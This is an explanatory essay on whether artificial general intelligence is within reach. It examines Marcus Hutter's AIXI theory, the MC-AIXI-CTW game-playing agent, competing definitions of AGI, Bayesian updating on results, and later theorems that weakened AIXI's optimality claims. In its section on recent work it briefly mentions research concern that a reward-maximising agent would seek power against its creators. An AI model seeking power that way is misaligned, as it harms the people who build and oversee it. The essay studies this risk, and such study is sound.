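# Is artificial general intelligence within reach? What early theory and game-playing agents show

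## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can solve, or learn to solve, the wide range of tasks that people can. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted to build one since the 1950s, but most of their successes have been narrow, such as chess programs that can only play chess. The term came later. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can build such a machine and how to tell whether they are getting closer.

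In February 2012 Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, gave a hopeful answer. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, looked back on ten years of work on a mathematical theory of the ideal agent, and on a recent program, derived from that theory, that had learned several small games without being told the rules. These achievements, Hutter wrote, give "new hope that the grand goal of Artificial General Intelligence is not elusive". The argument runs roughly like this:

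1. There is a sound and complete mathematical theory of general intelligence. It defines an ideal agent, AIXI, that could learn any learnable task.
2. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but a program called MC-AIXI-CTW approximates it, and the approximation works.
3. That one program, with no knowledge of any particular game, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man, Kuhn poker (a tiny card game) and others by trial and error.
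4. So there is new hope of reaching AGI.

The step from 3 to 4 needs a premise that Hutter leaves unstated, that learning small games is a step toward learning everything else, so the same approach will keep working as the tasks grow. The theory lends this some support, since AIXI is not tailored to particular tasks, and Hutter calls the program's results "only the beginning". But to run at all, the program leaves out most of what makes AIXI ideal, and premise 1 gives no guarantee about what remains.

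### Three readings of "not elusive"

Evidence for one reading of Hutter's phrase can be nearly worthless for another.

AGI might be *possible in principle*. Hutter mentions philosophical arguments that the goal "may even be elusive in principle", but he finds none of them convincing and says that declaring something impossible without strong evidence is close to unscientific. The game-playing program hardly bears on this, because people who think that no machine can match a human mind do not deny that a machine can learn noughts and crosses.

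AGI might be defined well enough to aim at. Hutter considered the lack of agreement on what intelligence is a key problem for the field, perhaps the key problem. The theory contributes most here, because with an agreed definition researchers can at least argue about which of two agents comes closer to the ideal. Someone could accept all of this and still expect AGI to take centuries to build.

The claim could also mean that AGI is *reachable soon*, say within a few decades. Many readers will take the words "new hope" to mean this, but Hutter does not assert it, and calls the future rate of progress "virtually impossible to predict". The experiments matter most for this reading, but a single success is also easiest to overrate here.

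### Agents, environments and rewards

Hutter states his claim in terms of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An *agent* chooses actions, and the *environment* is whatever responds to them. In each cycle, the environment returns an observation and a number called the *reward*.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a game of two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both 50-cent coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 earns an average of 50 cents a round, and an agent that always guesses 2 earns 25 cents. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the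 time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, and an agent that keeps count will switch to guessing 2 without being told about the bias or even the rules.

Pac-Man fits the same framework, with the screen as observation, the joystick as action and points as reward. An agent that scores badly in this framework may have failed at the task, or may never have found out what the task was. Legg and Hutter note this problem for tests on animals as well.

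### Four definitions of the goal

Under Hutter's own definition, which is the loosest, a system has general intelligence if it can solve many different problems "generally regarded to require human-level intelligence". The difficulty is that general opinion about which problems qualify can change. People once thought chess required human-level intelligence, but then IBM's Deep Blue played it at championship level largely by brute-force search.

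Legg and Hutter dropped the comparison with people. They boiled down dozens of informal definitions to one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Simple environments therefore dominate the sum, though every environment has some weight.

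Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It collects a great deal of reward in chess but little anywhere else, and chess is just one fairly complex environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that learner picks up some regularity in almost every environment. This ranking seems right for a measure of generality, but nobody can compute K exactly, so an agent's score can only be approximated. The formula also doesn't specify how high a score an agent needs to count as an AGI.

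*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, rather than as the sum of those skills. The definition takes into account what the system started with, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differed from the old ones. Skill alone is a poor measure because an experimenter can give a system any level of it through unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how poorly the system copes with anything new. This is why skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in people but poor evidence of it in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, whereas a chess program may contain only the results of its programmers' intelligence.

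Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. Their sum runs over all computable environments, most of which no person will ever meet. Chollet thinks this universality is not a reasonable goal for AI, and measures generality over tasks within human experience. If Chollet is right, a theorem about all computable environments could be true and still have little bearing on the kind of generality people want from machines.

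The most recent family of definitions again measures systems against people, and tries to specify which people and which abilities. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They propose to test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same tasks under the same conditions, and report what share of those adults the system beats. A system above the median on all ten faculties does at least as well as half of the sample on each one, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten does at least as well as almost everyone in it.

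This proposal builds on the *Levels of AGI* that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a "Competent" system as one that performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below "Competent".

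Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, put numbers on a similar idea. They require a system to match a well-educated adult on ten abilities, taken from a standard psychological model of human cognition and weighted at 10% each. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models had zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that such a profile fails the definition, which requires parity on every ability. The total can mislead, because a system with full marks on nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90% but still be unable to retain anything it had learned on the job. In this respect GPT-5 was almost the reverse of Hutter's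 program, which began with no knowledge of its games and learned them from experience.

A program that masters fifty arcade games after several years of simulated play on each could be judged differently under the four definitions. Under Hutter's definition, the judgment depends on whether people think arcade games need human-level intelligence. The program's score on Legg and Hutter's measure would probably rise, but the size of the increase depends on countless environments in which nobody has tried it. Chollet would mark it down for the years of play. Burnell and colleagues would want to see it learn something from a private test set.

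### Five questions to put to a result

Whichever definition one prefers, the same few facts about an experiment decide how much it bears on general intelligence.

1. *Was it the same agent throughout?* If the experimenters adjusted the program's settings for each game, they may have built several narrow agents with one name. The question has become harder to answer for modern systems, in which a model runs inside a harness, the software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, and concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends partly on the harness around it.

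2. *What did the designers build in?* In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. As Chollet observes, the programmer had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and coded the solution, so the intelligence on display was the programmer's.

3. *Was the task new?* It has to be new to the designers as well as to the agent. Chollet calls the ability to handle such tasks *developer-aware generalisation*, and argues that a benchmark with many tasks is still weak evidence if its tasks are public, because developers can prepare for fifty known games much as they prepare for one. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 use unfamiliar games for this reason.

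4. *How much experience did the agent use?* Legg and Hutter remark that an agent with enough time could succeed just by trying a vast number of possible solutions, which would take hardly any intelligence.

5. *Did success continue as the tasks grew harder?* A method can do well on noughts and crosses because noughts and crosses is small. Only a series of harder tasks can show whether size was the reason.

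### How far one success should move belief

A little arithmetic shows why these questions matter. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, has a convenient form in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if AGI is near ÷ chance of the result if AGI is far)

The fraction on the right, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more likely the result is in one case than in the other. If the result is likely in both cases, the ratio is close to 1, so multiplying by it changes little.

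In an invented example, an observer gives AGI a 20% chance of being near, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Then a program learns a small game. The observer thinks this had a 95% chance of happening if AGI is near and an 80% chance if it is far, since small games are within reach either way. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these chances, 0.95 ÷ 0.80 or about 1.19, gives new odds of about 0.30, so the observer's belief rises from 20% to about 23%.

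As is typical of easy tests, the pass changed the observer's belief only a little, and a failure would have changed it more. A failure had a 5% chance if the claim was true and a 20% chance if it was false, a ratio of 0.25, so belief would have fallen to about 6%.

Now suppose that an agent quickly learns a large set of games that neither it nor its designers have seen. The observer gives this result a 60% chance if AGI is near and a 10% chance if it is far. The ratio is 6, so the odds rise to 1.5 and the observer's belief that AGI is near rises from 20% to 60%. Both experiments are successes at games, but they differ in how surprising the success would be if AGI were far off.

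Results from several small games are not independent evidence. A program that has learned one small game will probably learn another of the same size whether AGI is near or far, so the fifth game adds much less than the first. If five games with a ratio of 1.19 each were independent, their combined ratio would be about 2.4, which would raise the observer's probability to 37%. The actual increase is smaller. Selective publication weakens the evidence further, because researchers tend to publish the games that worked.

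Nobody knows the true likelihoods, and two reasonable people could estimate them differently. The five questions mostly address one of them, the chance of seeing the result if AGI is far off. Built-in knowledge, public tasks and enormous amounts of practice all raise that chance, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined an older term for the same worry, the "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it in his long campaign against optimism about AI. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's description of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that even a trivial improvement to a program is progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress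 towards a moon landing.

Bar-Hillel was already talking this way in 1958, when John McCarthy presented *Programs with Common Sense*, a plan for a program that would reason about everyday matters in formal logic. *A historical anecdote from 1958, because I like history of computing* retells the discussion, in which Bar-Hillel complained that McCarthy's example left out obvious facts, such as that a taxi might be cheaper than driving, and doubted that "even the first step in bridging the gap has already been taken".

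Two early successes show what the critics had in mind. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If something blocked the operation, removing the obstacle became a new goal, and the procedure started again. This was enough for puzzles such as ferrying three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. But a person first had to describe each puzzle to the program, including the objects, the permitted operations and the differences that mattered. Longer problems also had too many possible sequences of operations to search. With ten possible operations at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and a hundred billion billion sequences of twenty.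 The program could discard most of these only if somebody had told it which differences mattered.

The other success was the *microworld*, a toy domain small enough for a program to cover completely. The best known belonged to SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970, which obeyed commands and answered questions about blocks and pyramids on a screen. According to notes on a talk by Dreyfus (1998), there was optimism at the time that researchers could duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger microworlds. This failed because a microworld's designer has already removed everything irrelevant, while in an ordinary kitchen or conversation, working out what is relevant is a large part of the problem. Lighthill (1973), in a review commissioned by the British government, strongly criticized basic research on robotics and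 language, and British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

Judged by the five questions, Hutter's program was a better first step than either of these. The General Problem Solver was one program for several puzzles, but people supplied its knowledge, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW had to learn what each game was about from its rewards. As with the programs of the 1970s, though, nobody yet knew whether its success would continue as the tasks grew.

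A good reply to Dreyfus is that some first steps do lead to further progress. Bar-Hillel's own record supplies an example. Bar-Hillel (1960) considered a story in which a boy finds his toy box and "the box was in the pen", and claimed that no existing or imaginable program could determine that "pen" here means a child's enclosure. Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving a translation machine an encyclopedia to draw on "utterly chimerical" (quoted in Macklovitch, 1995). Language models trained on enormous quantities of text, including encyclopedias, now routinely handle such sentences. Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong about what lay within reach, though possibly right that McCarthy's logic was not the way to get there.

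The perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958, is an even better example. Mitchell recounts a *New York Times* report that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious one day. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem. More elaborate networks in the 1980s again worked on simple examples but failed to scale. Then, from about 2010, data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods made the same line of work the source of nearly every major advance in AI. For fifty years an observer could have cited the perceptron as a textbook example of the first-step fallacy. Hutter similarly argues that the failure of the field's abandoned approaches shows at most that they were wrong or lacked the computing power.

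The fallacy is a fault in an inference, so pointing it out does not prove that the approach will fail. An early step that leads somewhere, like the perceptron in 1958, can look much like one that doesn't, like a monkey climbing a tree. The difference is whether the next steps succeed, and Hutter, to his credit, named some of those steps in advance.

The nearest goal on Hutter's list was arcade games. Hundreds of them besides Pac-Man date from the 1980s, and Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm mastered them all by trial and error alone. He thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might manage it. The games are only recreation, but they contain simple versions of things that matter in the real world, such as food, enemies, friends, obstacles and weapons. Modern virtual worlds could come next, with agents playing characters in role-playing games or working as software assistants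 on the internet, followed by "some selected real-world problems". Hutter set no dates for these stages and no limit on how much practice an agent might have at each.

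## What mathematical theory shows: the ideal agent AIXI

Hutter's argument begins with a premise that mathematicians can check, that AIXI is an ideal agent able to learn any learnable task. AIXI combines two older theories. In the 1950s Richard Bellman worked out how to choose the best sequence of actions when one knows how the environment will respond. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict data from an unknown source. In 2000 Hutter proposed putting Solomonoff's predictions into Bellman's equations, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out the idea at length. The resulting agent plans as if it knew the environment, using its best guess in place of knowledge.

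### Solomonoff's weighting of programs

Prediction without actions is the simpler case. Legg and Hutter use a question from an intelligence test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Almost everyone answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Both answers fit the data, so anyone who answers 10 is relying on something else, usually Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An older principle, due to Epicurus, is to keep every explanation that fits.

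Solomonoff followed both principles by keeping every program that could have produced the data and giving shorter programs more weight. Take a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from coin flips. The flips spell out a particular program p, of length ℓ(p) bits, with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). This probability is the program's weight. The probability that the machine's output begins with a string x is

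M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output on U begins with x

The probability of a given next symbol is M of the string with that symbol added, divided by M of the string so far. Learning happens through this division. Programs that contradict the new data drop out of the sum, and the surviving programs keep their relative weights. After 2, 4, 6, 8, programs for both formulas survive, but the program for the formula that leads to 58 is longer and so has a smaller share of the total.

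The only remaining choice is the machine U. Programs would have different lengths on another universal machine, but a fixed translation program lets one machine run the other's programs, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the translator. The choice therefore matters little for prediction, though it turned out to matter much more for agents.

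### How good the predictions are

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge quickly on the truth. Let μ be the true source of the data, which may be random, and let K(μ) be its Kolmogorov complexity. The only assumption is that some program can compute the source's probabilities. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the result, up to a constant,

total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

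The error at each step is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the true ones. For a source with a 100-bit program, the squared errors over infinitely many steps add up to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. The squared error can therefore reach 0.01 on no more than about 6,930 steps on average.

The reason is easiest to see when the source emits one fixed sequence of bits. If a 100-bit program produces the sequence, that program alone contributes 2^(−100) to M, so M of the sequence never falls below 2^(−100). M of the sequence is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each correct bit. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below one half, the product falls by more than half. Since the product can't fall below 2^(−100), this happens fewer than 100 times.

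Hutter extended the result to decisions. If a predictor that knows μ makes L errors in expectation, Solomonoff's method makes at most 2K(μ) ln 2 + 2√(L × K(μ) ln 2) more. For a 100-bit source, this allows up to 665 extra errors (about 67%) when the informed predictor makes 1,000, and about 16,800 (less than 2%) when it makes a million.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that any other weighting with a short program can improve the bound by at most a constant, and that for most sources a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. With unlimited computing power, prediction is close to a solved problem.

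### From predicting to acting

An agent's actions change what it observes next, so AIXI uses programs that take the agent's actions as input. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

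- k is the current cycle and m is the last one, so the agent has a fixed lifetime.
- aₖ is the action in cycle k, oₖ is the observation that follows, and rₖ is the reward.
- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what the program outputs on the universal machine when the agent takes actions a₁ to aₘ.
- Σ adds up over all possibilities, max takes the largest value, and arg max picks the action that gives it.

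The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting, limited to programs that reproduce the whole history so far and then continue it in one particular way. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. The remaining max and Σ symbols alternate because the agent's choices and the environment's responses alternate. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max assumes that the agent will make the best choice given what the environment has returned so far. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent's best reply instead of taking an average.

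In a toy case, an agent faces a machine with two levers and has two pulls left. Only three programs could be running the machine, and the agent observes only the payment.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share at the start | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Share if right pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3 | 0 the first time, then 8 | 1/3 |

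An agent that looked only one pull ahead would choose the left lever, which always gives 3. The right lever gives 8 only under program B, so it averages 2.

AIXI compares the two possible first pulls. If it starts with the left lever, it learns nothing, because all three programs predict a payment of 3, so it pulls left again and finishes with 6. If it starts with the right lever, there is a 1/4 chance of receiving 8. Only B fits that payment, so AIXI would pull right again and finish with 16. There is a 3/4 chance of receiving 0, which rules out B. The remaining weights, 1/4 for A and 1/8 for C, then become probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A second right pull would pay an average of 8 × 1/3, or about 2.67, so AIXI would switch to the left lever and finish with 3. Starting with the right lever therefore averages 1/4 × 16 + 3/4 × 3 = 6.25, which is more than 6, so AIXI pulls the right lever first.

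AIXI explores here without a separate rule for exploring, because what it might learn from the first pull makes the second pull worth more. But if the right lever gives a reward of 0 and C is the true program, AIXI switches to the left lever and gets 3, when another pull of the right lever would have given it 8.

### Why good prediction is not enough

In that last case, AIXI predicts the left lever's outcome correctly but has not learned what the right lever would have done. When extended to agents, Solomonoff's bound guarantees only that AIXI's predictions converge on the truth for the actions it takes. To act well, an agent also needs good predictions about actions it has not taken, and accuracy about the actions it takes does not guarantee this.

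Two of Hutter's examples show how much harder acting is than predicting. In the first, the agent's opening move sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. There are two such environments, and the move that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. Whichever move an uninformed agent makes first, it ends up in hell in one of them, and nothing it learns afterwards can get it out. By contrast, a predictor that guesses one symbol wrong can still predict later symbols correctly.

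In the second example, which works like a combination lock, only one of a very large number of actions gives a reward. If the correct action takes 20 bits to describe, there are about a million candidates, and in the worst case any agent has to try nearly all of them. A predictor facing a fixed sequence of the same complexity makes about 20 serious errors. The number of errors grows like K(μ) for prediction and like 2^K(μ) for this kind of search, so no useful guarantee for agents can depend on complexity alone.

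Every agent that starts without knowledge faces the same two environments, so this problem is not specific to AIXI. But it does restrict what "any learnable task" can mean, because an agent cannot learn a task by trial and error if one wrong move can ruin everything.

### The optimality claims of 2000 to 2012

Because a bound like Solomonoff's was unattainable, Hutter looked for weaker senses in which AIXI might be the best possible agent. In 2003 he stated his main claim as an expectation: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". The claim had three sources of support.

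One was the Legg–Hutter measure, which gives each agent π a score Υ(π). AIXI maximises expected reward under the measure's own weighting of environments, so it gets the highest possible score:

max Υ(π) = Υ(AIXI)

This support is weaker than it looks because it is close to circular. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived the measure from an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

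The measure does have some independent appeal, because it ranks simple agents sensibly. A learner that remembers only its last observation cannot discover that alternating between two actions brings reward, so it scores below one with a longer memory. Looking ahead also raises an agent's score. In a playground with a slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward each cycle, while climbing gives nothing at first and then 16 times as much on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward rests forever, apart from random moves. However, the measure has a weakness in that simple environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet these hardly affect an agent's score.

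Hutter also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that any agent that does better than AIXI in one environment does worse in at least one other.

The last argument for AIXI concerned variants that consider a smaller class of environments. An agent is *self-optimising* if its average reward eventually approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter proved that if any agent is self-optimising in every environment in a class, the AIXI variant built for that class is too. The result covers slot machines with unknown odds, repeated games, and many environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. It cannot cover all computable environments, because these include the heaven and hell environments, where the agent cannot recover from a wrong first action.

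Hutter was more cautious about these results than the one-line summary from 2012 suggests. In 2009 he wrote that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking" and that, unlike with induction, nobody could claim victory yet. The 2012 article also says only that AIXI is "likely" optimal in stronger senses.

### How later theorems weakened the claims

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a stronger sense of optimality in two forms. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if in every environment it eventually acts as well as an informed agent would from that point on. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if it does so only on average, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become ever rarer. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was optimal in the weak sense, but in 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent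 with a fixed prior is. At some point AIXI stops exploring, as in the lever example, and if the environment later offers something better, AIXI never finds it.

Lattimore and Hutter then showed that for ordinary ways of discounting the future, no agent is optimal in the strong sense. Suppose an environment has two buttons, "up", which gives a reward of ½, and "down", which gives nothing. An optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" presses, because each run loses reward. A second environment looks identical, except that a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further press. The agent never makes such a run, so it never learns which environment it is in, and in the second one it never earns as much as it could.

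If the value of future rewards shrinks by a fixed fraction per step, an agent much like AIXI but with added bursts of exploration succeeds in the weak sense in every deterministic computable environment. No computer can run that agent either. For some other ways of discounting, in which the agent looks further ahead as it ages, even success in the weak sense is impossible.

Oddly, an agent that enters an inescapable hell counts as optimal in both senses from then on, since an informed agent in the same place could do no better.

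Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, present a more damaging result about the choice of universal machine, and Hutter's co-authorship makes it hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding. They construct a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a large weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed policy, which can be any policy that a computer can run, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it.

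If the prior makes this threat about 99% likely and rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from the policy is worth less than 0.01 on average. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Its belief in the threat never falls, because while it obeys, the threatening environment produces the same observations as the ordinary ones. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI follows it and does worse than an agent that guesses at random.

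This result is so awkward because the change in the machine is small. Leike and Hutter calculate that, for a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs about 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. A predictor that switched to the dogmatic machine would risk only about 7 more errors over an infinite sequence, but an agent that did so might never explore again.

The same construction shows that AIXI does not always get the highest score. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a Legg–Hutter measure that uses another universal machine. Conversely, any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of machine. AIXI is the most intelligent agent only when the measure and the agent use the same machine.

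Pareto optimality fails for the simpler reason that every agent has it. Any rival that seems to dominate an agent must at some point act differently from it. Some computable environment leads both to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original agent's choice and 0 forever for any other. The rival gets less reward there, so it does not dominate. The same argument applies to an agent that acts at random. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal was correct, but it did not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

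Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI remains that is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine, and that AIXI is a "relative theory". However, they designed their machines to make AIXI behave badly. Nobody has shown that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic agent, and the guarantees for restricted classes, such as environments in which every mistake is reversible, still hold. But no one has a principled way to exclude the bad machines. One could require a short translation to and from some trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by averaging over how easily machines simulate one another, but found that the average does not exist.

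Adding exploration helps with the bias. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) is asymptotically optimal in the weak sense for any choice of machine, but to achieve this it must take actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous.

### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that there is a limit to how closely a short, practical program can approach Solomonoff's method. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can write a second program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit of it wrong. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it just adds the step that flips the bit.

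Every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. To learn all sequences of complexity up to n, a predictor must itself have a complexity of about n bits, even with unlimited time and data. AIXI's definition fits on one line only because it doesn't have to be computable.

The theorem limits how universal a program can be, but a program can be useful without being universal. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, such as a long random string that repeats forever. Tasks that people care about may be much more like these than like sequences designed to defeat a particular program. But a program that approximates AIXI cannot be as general as AIXI. The tasks it can learn depend on the predictors its designers gave it, and only experiments can show whether those are the right ones.

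Proofs may not help much with this either. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of mathematics rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg shows that this limit applies to prediction algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity, so there are powerful algorithms that mathematicians cannot prove are powerful.

### Work since 2015

Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt published a textbook on the theory, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024. Since then, researchers have tried to remove particular assumptions from the theory in several papers.

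*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces reward with more general utility functions, partly out of concern that an agent maximising reward would seek power to the detriment of its creators. AIXI is separate from its environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the framework to an agent that is part of the world it predicts and that learns alongside other agents. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an agent, AIQI, that applies universal induction to the total reward following an action rather than to the whole environment, as AIXI does.

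*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) also returns to the question of which machine to use. It starts from an "information vantage point", a universal computer plus a source of information it can consult. Relative to this vantage point, another predictor can beat Solomonoff's method only to the extent that it already contained information about the data. This is a good reason to accept the prior once the vantage point is fixed, but people with different vantage points can still disagree. The result also concerns prediction, where the choice of machine was never the serious problem.

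None of this restores the claim that AIXI is the best agent in a sense everyone must accept. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that objective guarantees of optimality are difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed in so many environments.

### What a theorem can support

Of the three readings of "not elusive", the theory still best supports the claim that AGI is defined well enough to aim at. Its definition is precise enough that Orseau, Leike and others could prove parts of the original account wrong. But the definition depends on a choice of machine, so two researchers who choose differently may rank the same agents in opposite orders.

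The theory also gives some support to the claim that AGI is possible in principle. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Their proof uses an agent that looks up AIXI's actions for the first k cycles in a table and ignores later cycles, because discounting makes their rewards negligible. But the table is impractical. With only four possible responses from the environment in each cycle, twenty cycles require about 370 billion entries, and the proof gives no method for finding them. The proof also does not answer the objection that a high score on this measure is not what people mean by human-level intelligence.

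No theorem here supports the claim that AGI is reachable soon. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that an agent's score can in principle keep rising with more computing power and data "given the right algorithms", but the theorems do not show how to find those algorithms, how much computing power they need, or how long the search will take.

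## The criticism that the theory was only a theory

In 2012 Hutter wrote that MC-AIXI-CTW's success at small games was "finally muting earlier critique that UAI is only a theory". UAI stands for Universal Artificial Intelligence, his name for the theory behind AIXI. Hutter did not name the critics, and the only complaint he described was that no computer can run AIXI. Critics of theory-first work had raised several other objections, some of them before AIXI existed, and success at small games could address only a few of these.

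### No computer can run it

In 2003 Hutter called this the theory's major drawback and offered a version, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only agent programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose an action.

In each cycle, every candidate program proposes an action and outputs an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXItl carries out the action that comes with the highest estimate. A bad program could win this contest by always outputting a huge number, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overestimate, judged by AIXI's own weighting of environments. The procedure is:

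1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of bits of a chosen length and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its reward. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far, and stop any that takes more than t steps.
4. Carry out the action with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

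Hutter proved that no program within these limits can justify a higher estimate than AIXItl does. But AIXItl has about 2^l programs to run, so each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. A limit of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, allows 10^30 programs. A computer that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action, and each extra bit would double that time. Checking the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

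The guarantee also has gaps. A program that acts well loses to a worse one with a higher proven estimate. The winner can change in every cycle, so each program has to continue what another one started, which Hutter compares to taking over a stranger's game of chess.

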